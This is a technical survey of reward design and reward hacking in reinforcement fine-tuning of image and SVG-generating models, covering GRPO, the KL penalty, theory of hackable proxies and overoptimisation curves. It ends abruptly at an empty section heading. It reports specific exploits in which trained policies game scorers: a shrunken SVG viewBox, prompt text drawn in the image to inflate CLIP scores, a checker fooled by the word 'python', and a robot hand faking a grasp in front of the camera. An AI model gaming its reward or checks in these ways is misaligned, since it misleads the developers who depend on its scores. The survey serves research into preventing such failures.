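# Weighting composite rewards and preventing reward hacking in multimodal reinforcement fine-tuning

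## Reinforcement fine-tuning with several rewards

Reinforcement fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained model on its own outputs. The model produces several outputs for a prompt, an automatic procedure scores them, and training updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The technique first became standard for language models, and researchers now also apply it to models that generate or interpret images, video and graphics code. Visual outputs are hard to score because a picture can have the right colours but the wrong labels. Developers therefore tend to add several scores together, but it is hard to choose and weight them so that a higher total still means a better result.

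In *Back2Struct*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to turn a picture of a flowchart into SVG code, a text format that describes vector graphics as separate shapes, lines and labels. If the code is good, a user can open the flowchart in PowerPoint and move a box, which isn't possible with a screenshot. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate reference SVG files by predicting each next token (a short piece of text), using about 73,000 pairs of images and code.

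Imitation penalises code that draws the correct picture but differs from the reference, for example in the order of attributes or the form of the coordinates. It also counts a syntax error as one wrong token among thousands, though that error may stop the whole file from rendering. On a benchmark of 1,000 diagrams, 52.3% of the starting model's files rendered. The figure was 42.8% after imitation, even though average similarity to the target images had risen slightly, and 71.5% after reinforcement fine-tuning.

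Imitation still seems to be a necessary first stage, because a model that rarely writes a usable drawing gives reinforcement learning few good outputs to reward. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured pixel error on a similar image-to-SVG task. Imitation alone reduced the error from 23.10 to 8.60. Reinforcement alone reached only 14.23, and imitation followed by reinforcement reached 4.42.

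### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, and one output sampled from it is a rollout. In a training step on the flowchart task, the policy receives an image as the prompt and writes a group of SVG files, which differ because it samples each token at random. Yan and colleagues sampled four rollouts per image, while Rodriguez and colleagues sampled 64 for each of 32 images, or 2,048 per step. A renderer turns each file into pixels, scoring programs compare the result with the original image, and a formula combines their scores into a single number, the file's reward.

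Ordinary training would need to calculate how a small change in the parameters changes the final picture, but randomly choosing discrete tokens prevents this. Reinforcement learning needs only the probability of the file and the reward at the end.

The next job is to decide which rewards count as good. Most of the work on visual models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a text-only mathematics model. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The result is the rollout's advantage:

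Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over its group. Suppose four SVG files for one flowchart receive rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.0, the last because it failed to render. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are +1.00, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. The update raises the probability of the first three files, most strongly the first, and lowers that of the fourth. If the other three files had all scored 0.9, a file scoring 0.6 would have had a negative advantage and become less likely.

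Every token in a file receives the same advantage. The missing bracket in the fourth file therefore lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the correct ones, and training separates good tokens from bad ones only over many groups. If all four files score the same, every deviation from the mean is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Both SVG projects change the formula by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which matters more once the reward has several terms.

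Two methods limit how far the policy moves. The first, clipping, applies to a single update. For each rollout, the algorithm divides the rollout's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that sampled it. With a clipping limit of 0.2, the value Yan and colleagues used, the objective stops improving once a good rollout is more than 1.2 times as likely as before, or a bad one less than 0.8 times as likely. The next batch of rollouts is sampled from the updated policy, which becomes the new baseline for the ratio, so many small changes can still add up to a large one.

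The second device, the KL penalty, addresses that accumulated drift. It subtracts from the objective an amount that grows as the current policy diverges from a frozen reference model, usually the one from which training started. This difference is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions, and a coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The choice of β varies a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* and Yan and colleagues both set it to 0.04, while Rodriguez and colleagues set it to zero after finding that the penalty made the reward level off early. They suggest that an input image already leaves little room for the SVG to vary, but this may not be true of looser tasks such as drawing from a caption.

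### Three kinds of model

The flowchart model is a vision-language model, which takes in images and writes text. Whether the text is code for a renderer or an answer to a question about a photograph, each token is one decision, and the model receives the reward when the text is complete.

Autoregressive image generators work in much the same way, except that their tokens represent pieces of an image. GRPO needs almost no changes to train them. *AR-GRPO* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a generator that picks each token from a learned codebook of 16,384 entries. The scoring models run only after a decoder has converted the finished sequence into an image, because a single image token means little by itself.

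Diffusion and flow models generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it over a series of steps, rather than by producing a sequence of tokens. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats these steps as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy image, and the action is the choice of the slightly cleaner image that follows. Only the final image receives a reward, but the update changes the probability of every step that led to it.

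*From Competition to Synergy* (2025) notes that flow models need one more adjustment because their usual sampler is deterministic. The initial noise determines the rest of the path, so training has no alternative steps to compare. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the deterministic equation with one that adds fresh noise at every step while keeping the overall distribution of images at each moment the same. This let them compute a GRPO advantage for each image in a group and apply it along that image's path. They also cut the number of denoising steps to 10 during training, compared with 40 in normal use, and found that the rougher samples were good enough to learn from.

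Methods commonly reinforce the denoising path, but *DiffusionNFT* (2025) describes one that uses the rewards while training on the forward process, which adds noise to finished images. This method does not need the probability of a path, which earlier methods could only approximate.

### From several scores to one number

In all of these cases the advantage formula accepts one reward per rollout. If developers have several scores, which are the reward terms, they must first turn them into a composite reward. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

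R = Σₖ wₖ rₖ

Each rₖ is a reward term, and the developer chooses its weight wₖ. Yuan and colleagues set their weights to 1. Rodriguez and colleagues tuned theirs and, in some runs, changed one weight during training. Other composite rewards multiply terms, or include a term only when another condition holds.

The SVG task needs more than one reward term because pixel error alone can favor the wrong method. In Rodriguez and colleagues' tests, LIVE, a program that fits curves to an image, had the lowest error of any method, 2.22. But its files were on average about 18,300 tokens longer than the reference files, and such code is nearly useless for editing. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model had a higher error, 4.01, but its files were only about 250 tokens too long.

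A further problem with flowcharts is that an output can have high visual fidelity but low structural accuracy, or the reverse. Visual fidelity is how closely the rendered output resembles the target. Structural accuracy is whether the right elements, relations, text and data are present and correctly arranged. An arrow that points to the wrong box changes very few pixels but makes the chart incorrect. If the boxes have moved, the chart may look quite unlike the original even though every connection is correct.

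Image generation offers more direct evidence. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same autoregressive generator on different rewards and tracked a range of other scores during training. When the reward was a model of human preference, preference and aesthetic scores rose, but scores fell on whether the image contained what the prompt asked for. Training on an object detector's score had the opposite effect. Training on the sum of the two rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still oversaturated and unrealistic.

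Adding terms helps, but summing them also lets a gain in one offset a loss in another. With a weight of 1 on visual fidelity and 0.5 on structural accuracy, a rollout that loses 0.2 in structure and gains 0.1 in fidelity keeps the same reward. The weights determine how much of one quality makes up for a loss in another, whether or not the developer considered this when choosing them. A quality that no term measures can decline without lowering the reward. Yuan and colleagues combined terms for agreement with the prompt, image quality and realism, but none for variety. In one of their class-conditional tests, recall, which measures how much of the real range of images the generator covers, fell from 0.46 to 0.34 while a standard quality score rose. They suspect that GRPO itself contributes to the loss of variety by favouring whichever images in a group score highest.

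### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A composite reward is a proxy reward, a score that training optimises in place of the true goal. The true goal is what people want from the output, here an editable and correct flowchart. Nobody can directly compute how well an output meets this goal at every step, so researchers estimate it with human judgement or a stronger independent judge. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while performance on the true goal falls. Hong and colleagues use essentially this definition, and there is also a formal version, which concerns whether a given pair of rewards allows such a divergence.

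Rodriguez and colleagues encountered reward hacking in their SVG generation work. Their scoring code originally took the size of the comparison image from the viewBox, the line in an SVG file that specifies its dimensions. The policy learned to write files with a viewBox of one unit by one unit. The renderer then produced a tiny image, and the scoring code shrank the target to match. With nearly all the detail gone from both images, they matched closely, so the reward rose even though the drawings did not improve. Setting the rendering size from the input image removed the exploit.

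A noisy reward is a different problem from an exploitable one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) separated the two in a controlled experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used text-only language models, so applying the results to images is an inference, but the decimal arithmetic tasks let them measure true accuracy exactly. They damaged a perfect answer-checker in chosen ways and tracked both its score and the true accuracy. Moderate random errors slowed training but left final accuracy about the same. Random errors favour no particular behaviour, so the policy cannot exploit them.

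Systematic errors did more damage when they approved wrong answers. One faulty checker accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. By about step 50, it was passing nearly every wrong answer, the rollouts in a group hardly differed in reward, and accuracy stalled below its normal level. Another accepted any output containing the word "python". The model began to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number presented as the program's output, and accuracy collapsed to near zero. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome, and accuracy could collapse even when the checker approved very few wrong answers at first.

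Only the collapse fits the strict definition of reward hacking, since accuracy never fell in the stalled run. Egashira and colleagues use the term more loosely, for failures from systematic errors in general. The strict definition is more useful for deciding what to do about a run, because a stalled model may only need a sharper reward, whereas a hacked one has become worse and must be restored to an earlier checkpoint.

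In an ordinary failure to learn, by contrast, the proxy reward does not rise much either. One cause is groups in which every rollout gets the same score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a text-only study, notes that such a group adds almost nothing to the update, however many of its rollouts were wrong. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies another cause in a theoretical analysis: a bad output whose proxy reward is above the policy's starting average but below that of the best output. Training can linger near such an output, which slows progress. A flowchart with all its boxes but no arrows might be an example. If the bad output instead has a higher proxy reward than the best output, maximising the proxy can lead to hacking.

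The reward curve shows when a run has failed to learn, but it cannot distinguish hacking from success, since the reward rises in both. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains how this happens with automatic checkers. As a model produces more of the errors that the checker accepts, average reward can climb while performance on the intended task declines. Detecting this requires a held-out measure, a score not used in the training reward. Liu and colleagues tracked four such measures of image quality, but in their human-preference runs without a KL penalty, none showed a decline even though the variety of the images had collapsed.

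## How optimising a proxy goes wrong: classic cases and theory

Much of what researchers know about reward hacking comes from video games, simulated robots and text-only language models. The outputs in these settings differ from images and graphics code, but the theory applies to any policy trained to increase a score, and several of the experiments used composite rewards.

### Two early cases

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal well enough. The trained agent instead circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit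 other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the case to a faulty shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping is safe if it rewards only the change in some measure of progress, because a full circle then adds essentially no reward. The CoastRunners targets gave reward again on every lap, so circling was the better way to score, and a stronger training algorithm would not have helped.

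Even a small bonus for reaching an intermediate state can lead a policy to abandon the final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either pursue a final goal worth M points or stay at a useful intermediate state. Reaching the final goal commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state, so the average reward per step is low. If the proxy gives just M/20 for each step at the intermediate state, the best policy under that proxy never leaves it. A composite reward has a similar weakness if a small term rewards something the policy can repeat, such as adding one more label to a flowchart.

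In CoastRunners a program computed the score. The other case involves people judging what they saw on a screen. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without a programmed reward. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. A reward model then learned to predict their choices from this formula:

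P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the reward model's totals for the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 73%. Reinforcement learning maximised the model's reward while people kept comparing new clips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a report on the same project, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and the object, which misled evaluators into thinking it had grasped it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

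This early exploit of a visual judgement differs from an error in the reward model, because even a model that predicted the evaluators' choices perfectly would have rewarded the fake grasp. The single flat view hid the difference between a fake grasp and a real one, and more comparisons from the same camera would probably not have helped. Scorers that see only a rendered image are limited in the same way, since they cannot tell whether a flowchart's label is editable text or curves shaped like letters.

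Christiano and colleagues also found a failure caused by the reward model. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the volleys went on indefinitely. The comparisons used clips from the early policy, which contained too little information about the behaviour that appeared later.

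### When a pair of rewards is hackable

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace such failures to Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law gives no way to tell which measures will fail. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the question precise. Let J₁(π) be the expected reward of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected reward under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

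J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward J₁ and a true reward J₂ are hackable over a set of policies if changing from some policy π to another policy π′ in the set raises J₁ but lowers J₂. If no two policies in the set have this relation, the pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot simply picks which rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but its true reward is 1 instead of 2.

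The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose a policy cleans the attic and the kitchen nine times out of ten and otherwise does nothing. It earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, so switching to that policy raises the proxy but nearly halves the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same expected reward. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each non-trivial reward has a direction in which shifting these frequencies increases it most. If the two directions differ and the policy can make small shifts of every kind, some shift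 raises one reward and lowers the other. The result also holds for sets containing only policies that are nearly optimal for one of the rewards, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But for a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

The models discussed here are stochastic policies, and training can shift their probabilities by small amounts. A composite reward is therefore hackable whenever its weights differ from the ones people would choose, even if every term is measured perfectly. With the earlier example's weights of 1 for visual fidelity and 0.5 for structural accuracy, a change that gains 0.1 in fidelity and loses 0.15 in structure raises the proxy by 0.025. If people value the two equally, the same change lowers true quality by 0.05. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) has since shown in text-only models that the rule for combining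 rewards can cause hacking even when each reward is sound.

The theorem concerns only whether a bad change exists, however small its effect and however unlikely training is to find it, so it doesn't predict that a given run will go wrong. It also treats both directions alike, so a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward makes a pair hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing agent that might in principle solve climate change, though failing to find that policy in training isn't a practical concern. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest counting only reversals that are large enough, or likely enough, to matter.

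Developers therefore can't establish safety by inspecting the reward formula alone. They also have to limit which policies training can reach, or how hard it optimises, and then check the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how much it can help to consider a smaller set of policies. It proves, under its assumptions, that a repaired proxy and the true reward are unhackable over a set containing only the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for that proxy. This is close to what a developer wants to know, which is whether the trained model is better than the one it replaces.

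### Qualities the proxy leaves out

A proxy with the wrong weights still gives some reward for every quality, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied proxies that omit some qualities altogether. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources mean that the attributes eventually compete. An artificial agent keeps increasing its score on a proxy that covers only some of these attributes.

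A small example shows what happens. Suppose an image generator can divide nine units of effort between colour, layout and anatomy, and true quality is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. The square root builds in diminishing returns, since each extra unit of effort on colour improves the picture less than the last. An equal split is best. If the proxy scores only colour and layout, effort moves away from anatomy:

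| Colour | Layout | Anatomy | Proxy | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.74 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The proxy rises by about the same amount at each step, while the loss in true quality grows from 0.04 to 0.16 and then to 0.76. Most of the loss comes from removing the last unit of effort on anatomy.

If the generator starts with unused capacity, optimising the same proxy helps at first. Starting from one unit on each quality, the generator can raise colour and layout to 4 units each while leaving anatomy unchanged, which raises true quality from 3.00 to 5.00. After that, the proxy can increase further only if anatomy gets worse.

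Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The harm can still be limited, as in the example, where anatomy can't fall below zero and so true quality never drops below 4.24. Their stronger result, that the person ends up arbitrarily badly off, requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and that pushing the world too far in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns or rising costs can produce the second condition.

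They also simulated a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. For every pair of attributes they put in the proxy, overall utility eventually fell below its starting level.

The model assumes that qualities compete, which may not be true early in training. Improving layout might also improve anatomy if both depend on a general ability to draw. But Yuan and colleagues' image generator, trained with a reward that had no term for variety, lost variety, which is consistent with the theory.

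Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes at their current values, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. The other is to revise the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever people currently care about most. This provably helps over short stretches if the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to respond. In a training run, the equivalent would be to pause at intervals, inspect the outputs, and add or reweight reward terms.

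### How far to optimise a reward model

None of this theory predicts when quality will begin to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured that point in text-only models from the GPT-3 series. Asking people to rate outputs throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They kept 10% of these for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

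They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept increasing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL

KL is the divergence of the trained policy from the starting policy, and R is zero at the start. The coefficient α describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly that benefit declines. Best-of-n followed a similar curve, d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues proposed this form using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment with n up to 60,000.

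The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times d. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, a KL divergence of about 7.4, and falls back to zero when d is 7.4. Reducing β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. In the experiments, larger proxy reward models had a lower β, while α hardly changed. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more optimisation before the gold score peaks.

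Gao and colleagues suggest that the two coefficients reflect different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy makes optimisation less effective. If noise and true quality are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, true quality rises only half as much as the proxy, but it never falls. The decline must have another source, most likely outputs so unlike the reward model's training data that its scores become unreliable. This fits the contrast between random and systematic errors that Egashira and colleagues later found.

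With fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original work never established an explicit law for the size of the preference dataset.

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked much like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a KL limit chosen for one method can't simply be carried over to another.

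*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the curve to methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It replaced the gold score with GPT-4's judgements of which response was better. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. Correcting the objective for response length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

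All of this evidence comes from text, and the gold standard was itself a model. The experiments therefore capture the proxy's errors in imitating its judge, but not the judge's own errors. If the fake grasp had fooled the judge, it would have counted as a success. It is reasonable to expect the same rise and fall with an image or SVG reward, but the position of the peak has to be measured again.

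### Sudden failures in more capable models

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found failures less gradual than Gao and colleagues' smooth curves, so a developer may not see quality level off in time to stop. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, managing blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained policies whose parameter counts varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task.

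In one traffic task, the policy controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed instead. Small policies merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Policies beyond a certain size stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the average commute became much longer because some drivers never reached their destination.

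Larger policies lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those the drop came with an abrupt change in behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. These changes would have been hard to predict from a trend fitted to the smaller policies. The researchers tried to detect them by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy, but every detector did poorly on at least one task.

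The nine proxies were faulty in three ways. Four used the right qualities with the wrong weights, and with one of these the true reward fell as policies grew. Four measured a different quantity from the one intended, such as speed instead of commuting time, and with three of these the true reward fell. The last measured speed only near the junction, and the true reward fell there too. Nine cases are too few to show that wrong weights are the milder fault. In Riverraid, one misweighted proxy seemed harmless as policies grew but lowered the true reward when training went on for longer.

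These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, whose larger policy reached its best gold score at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one. But they compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and both were language models already trained to follow instructions. Pan and colleagues compared many more sizes in simulators, where a new strategy could suddenly become possible. Gao and colleagues also expected that their curves would no longer apply to models that could deliberately manipulate the reward. A reward that was safe for one visual model may therefore not be safe for a larger one.

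### Proxies that work only near the starting policy

Pan and colleagues also found that, in most of their tasks, the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated across rollouts, even in some runs that ended in hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) built a definition of reward hacking around this observation in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that people choose a proxy because it tracks the goal across the behaviour they have in mind. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic when cars drive as people normally do, but not when a car can block a slip road indefinitely.

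In their definition, a proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, usually the one from which training starts. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. This excludes rewards that never resembled the goal, which the definition by Skalse and colleagues does not exclude. Because the comparison is with the base policy rather than the best checkpoint, the image generator whose score rose from 3.00 to 5.00 and then fell to 4.24 would not count as hacked, although stopping sooner would have produced a better model.

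Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, a small grid game and a text-only language model. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Unrestricted optimisation then broke the correlation and pushed the true reward below the base policy's level. In the language model test, which used a larger reward model's score as the true reward, that score fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

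They also proved how much improvement a correlated proxy can guarantee. With both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and r as the correlation between them,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is 1 if the new policy concentrates evenly on half of the base policy's outputs, and 9 if it concentrates evenly on a tenth. Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy scores follow a normal distribution. Keeping the best-scoring half of the outputs raises the proxy by 0.80 standard deviations and guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. Keeping the best tenth raises the proxy by 1.76, but the lower bound on the true gain falls to −0.06. True quality may well have improved further, but the correlation no longer guarantees any improvement, because it only weakly constrains true quality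 on the rare outputs that now dominate.

This gives a theoretical reason to penalise distance from the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that χ² measures this distance better than KL because it grows much faster when the policy favours outputs that were rare under the starting policy. Their language model results are only weak evidence for this, since the true reward reached 16.94 with a χ² penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, a smaller difference than the spread between the KL runs. Measuring distance by the situations a policy reaches, instead of its individual actions, brought a larger improvement. In the glucose task, a penalty on actions gave no improvement over the base policy, since many slightly low doses of insulin added up to dangerous glucose levels. For a language model that writes a single response, measuring distance by situations is equivalent to measuring it by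 actions.

Developers often check a score by comparing it with human ratings of the starting model's outputs. A high correlation is a good reason to begin training on the score, but it is weak evidence that the score will match human ratings of the outputs the model produces later in training. To check that, developers need new ratings of outputs from later checkpoints, especially the highest-scoring outputs.

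## Choosing terms for visual fidelity and structural accuracy

When a model writes code that renders to an image, developers can score the image, the code or both. The image shows whether the result looks right, and the code shows what the image hides, such as whether a label is editable text. Rodriguez and colleagues' image-to-SVG reward is a weighted sum of terms for pixel error, similarity of learned image features and code length. A program can compute all of them from the input image and the reference SVG, so the team didn't have to collect human ratings or train a reward model. Later projects kept this general form and changed the terms.

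### Comparing pixels

Rodriguez and colleagues first standardise each image by subtracting its mean pixel value and dividing by its standard deviation. With N pixel values per image, the pixel term is then

R = 1 − (1/N) Σ (target − output)², clipped to lie between −1 and 1.

They standardise the images so that large uniform regions and differences in exposure don't dominate the score. Both images then have a variance of 1, so the mean squared difference between them is 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their pixels, and the reward is 2ρ − 1. A perfect copy scores 1, and an output with no correlation to the target scores −1. The term can't detect a change that leaves the correlation intact, so a flowchart drawn in pale grey on white gets the same score as the same flowchart drawn in black.

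Small errors in position are a bigger problem, especially for thin lines. On a test set of icons not used in training, reinforcement fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's pixel error from 6.16 to 7.38, although feature similarity to the targets improved from 85.2 to 90.0. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the higher pixel error to the icons' sparse black strokes on white, where a slight misalignment changes many pixels. That seems likely, but they have no human ratings of these icons to confirm which measure was right.

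Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Chart2SVG*, trained a model to turn images of charts into SVG and designed their pixel terms for charts. They average three measures. The first is foreground overlap:

overlap = |dilate(P) ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

T is the set of pixels in the target that are darker than near-white, and P is the same set for the output. Dilation thickens the output's shapes by two pixels on every side, so that a slight misalignment still counts as a match. The second measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), puts the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale in decibels, which they divide by 40 and cap at 1:

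R = min(1, 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE) / 40)

The third is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness and contrast and checks whether light and dark areas coincide:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) × (2|σₓᵧ| + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)

μ is an image's mean, σ² is its variance and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two images. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable. SSIM normally averages this quantity over many small windows, but Cui and colleagues compute it once over the whole blurred greyscale image, which makes it less sensitive to local errors. Neither this version nor foreground overlap can distinguish a red bar from a green one of the same brightness, so PSNR is needed to detect wrong colours.

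The foreground overlap term helped keep outputs usable. Cui and colleagues count an output as a failure if it doesn't render or if background fills more than 97% of it. On charts from an unfamiliar collection, their 4-billion-parameter model failed 0.52% of the time with all the reward terms and 9.87% of the time without foreground overlap. PSNR and SSIM may give too much credit for white space, but the failure rate combines mostly blank outputs with ones that don't render, so it can't confirm this explanation.

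Average foreground overlap fell from 0.377 to 0.264 after reinforcement fine-tuning, even though the reward included a version of this measure. PSNR rose from 6.8 to 14.0 decibels. Cui and colleagues point out that an output can cover the right area with the wrong shapes, so the overlap score before fine-tuning probably overstated the quality of the outputs.

Pixel terms also don't reliably ensure that the data are right. Cui and colleagues recovered the plotted values from the geometry of their 8-billion-parameter model's SVG files. Among charts where the number of values matched, numerical accuracy was only 18% for bar charts and 22% for line charts, though no other model they tested did better on either type.

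### Edges and learned features

A plain pixel comparison gives a large area of slightly wrong colour as much weight as a missing outline. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore added a version that compares edge maps, made with a Canny edge detector that keeps only the places where brightness changes sharply. They thickened and blurred these edges before applying the pixel comparison. The blur spreads each edge over several pixels, so a slightly displaced outline still overlaps with the correct one. But an edge map discards fill colours, so a pie chart with two colours swapped could score almost full marks.

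For similarity of content, developers use an embedding model, which converts an image into a list of numbers called features. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

s = f(output) · f(target) / (|f(output)| |f(target)|)

CLIP learns its features by matching images to captions, and DINOv2 learns from images alone. Rodriguez and colleagues chose DreamSim, which combines features from both kinds of model. Their reward is 1 − 2d, where d is the DreamSim distance between the two images. (The paper calls d a similarity, but the formula would then reward mismatches.) They also apply DreamSim to edge maps, which makes it less sensitive to colour and texture.

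Features usually change little when a shape moves by a few pixels. This helps if the target is a drawing of a strawberry, but a chart bar that is slightly too short shows the wrong number. Cui and colleagues left out feature similarity for this reason. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) kept it in *RefineSVG* for general image-to-SVG work because pixel error too heavily penalizes small shifts that people would hardly notice. Their term is the DINOv2 similarity s if s is at least 0.3, and zero otherwise, so a badly wrong drawing gets no reward from it.

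Rodriguez and colleagues tested combinations of their terms on a 3-billion-parameter model. Every version reduced pixel error from more than 7 after imitation alone to below 5, with small differences between versions: 4.77 with the pixel term alone, 4.90 with DreamSim alone, 4.50 with pixels and edges, and 4.55 with all the terms. Using all the terms gave the best results on SSIM and a separate perceptual measure, and tied for best on DINOv2 similarity. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, and DINOv2 similarity is not a fully held-out measure because DINOv2 is part of DreamSim. The experiment shows that the terms can work together, but it is weak evidence that any particular one is necessary.

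If the input is a caption instead of an image, CLIP can compare the caption directly with the drawing. Rodriguez and colleagues found that their policy learned to raise its CLIP score by writing the prompt as text in the picture instead of drawing what it described. They then removed text elements before scoring and added a vision-language model as a judge. Removing text wouldn't suit flowcharts, which need their labels. Even without this exploit, CLIP was a weak reward signal because drawings made of flat shapes and curves are unlike the natural images it was trained on.

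### Checking elements, text and data

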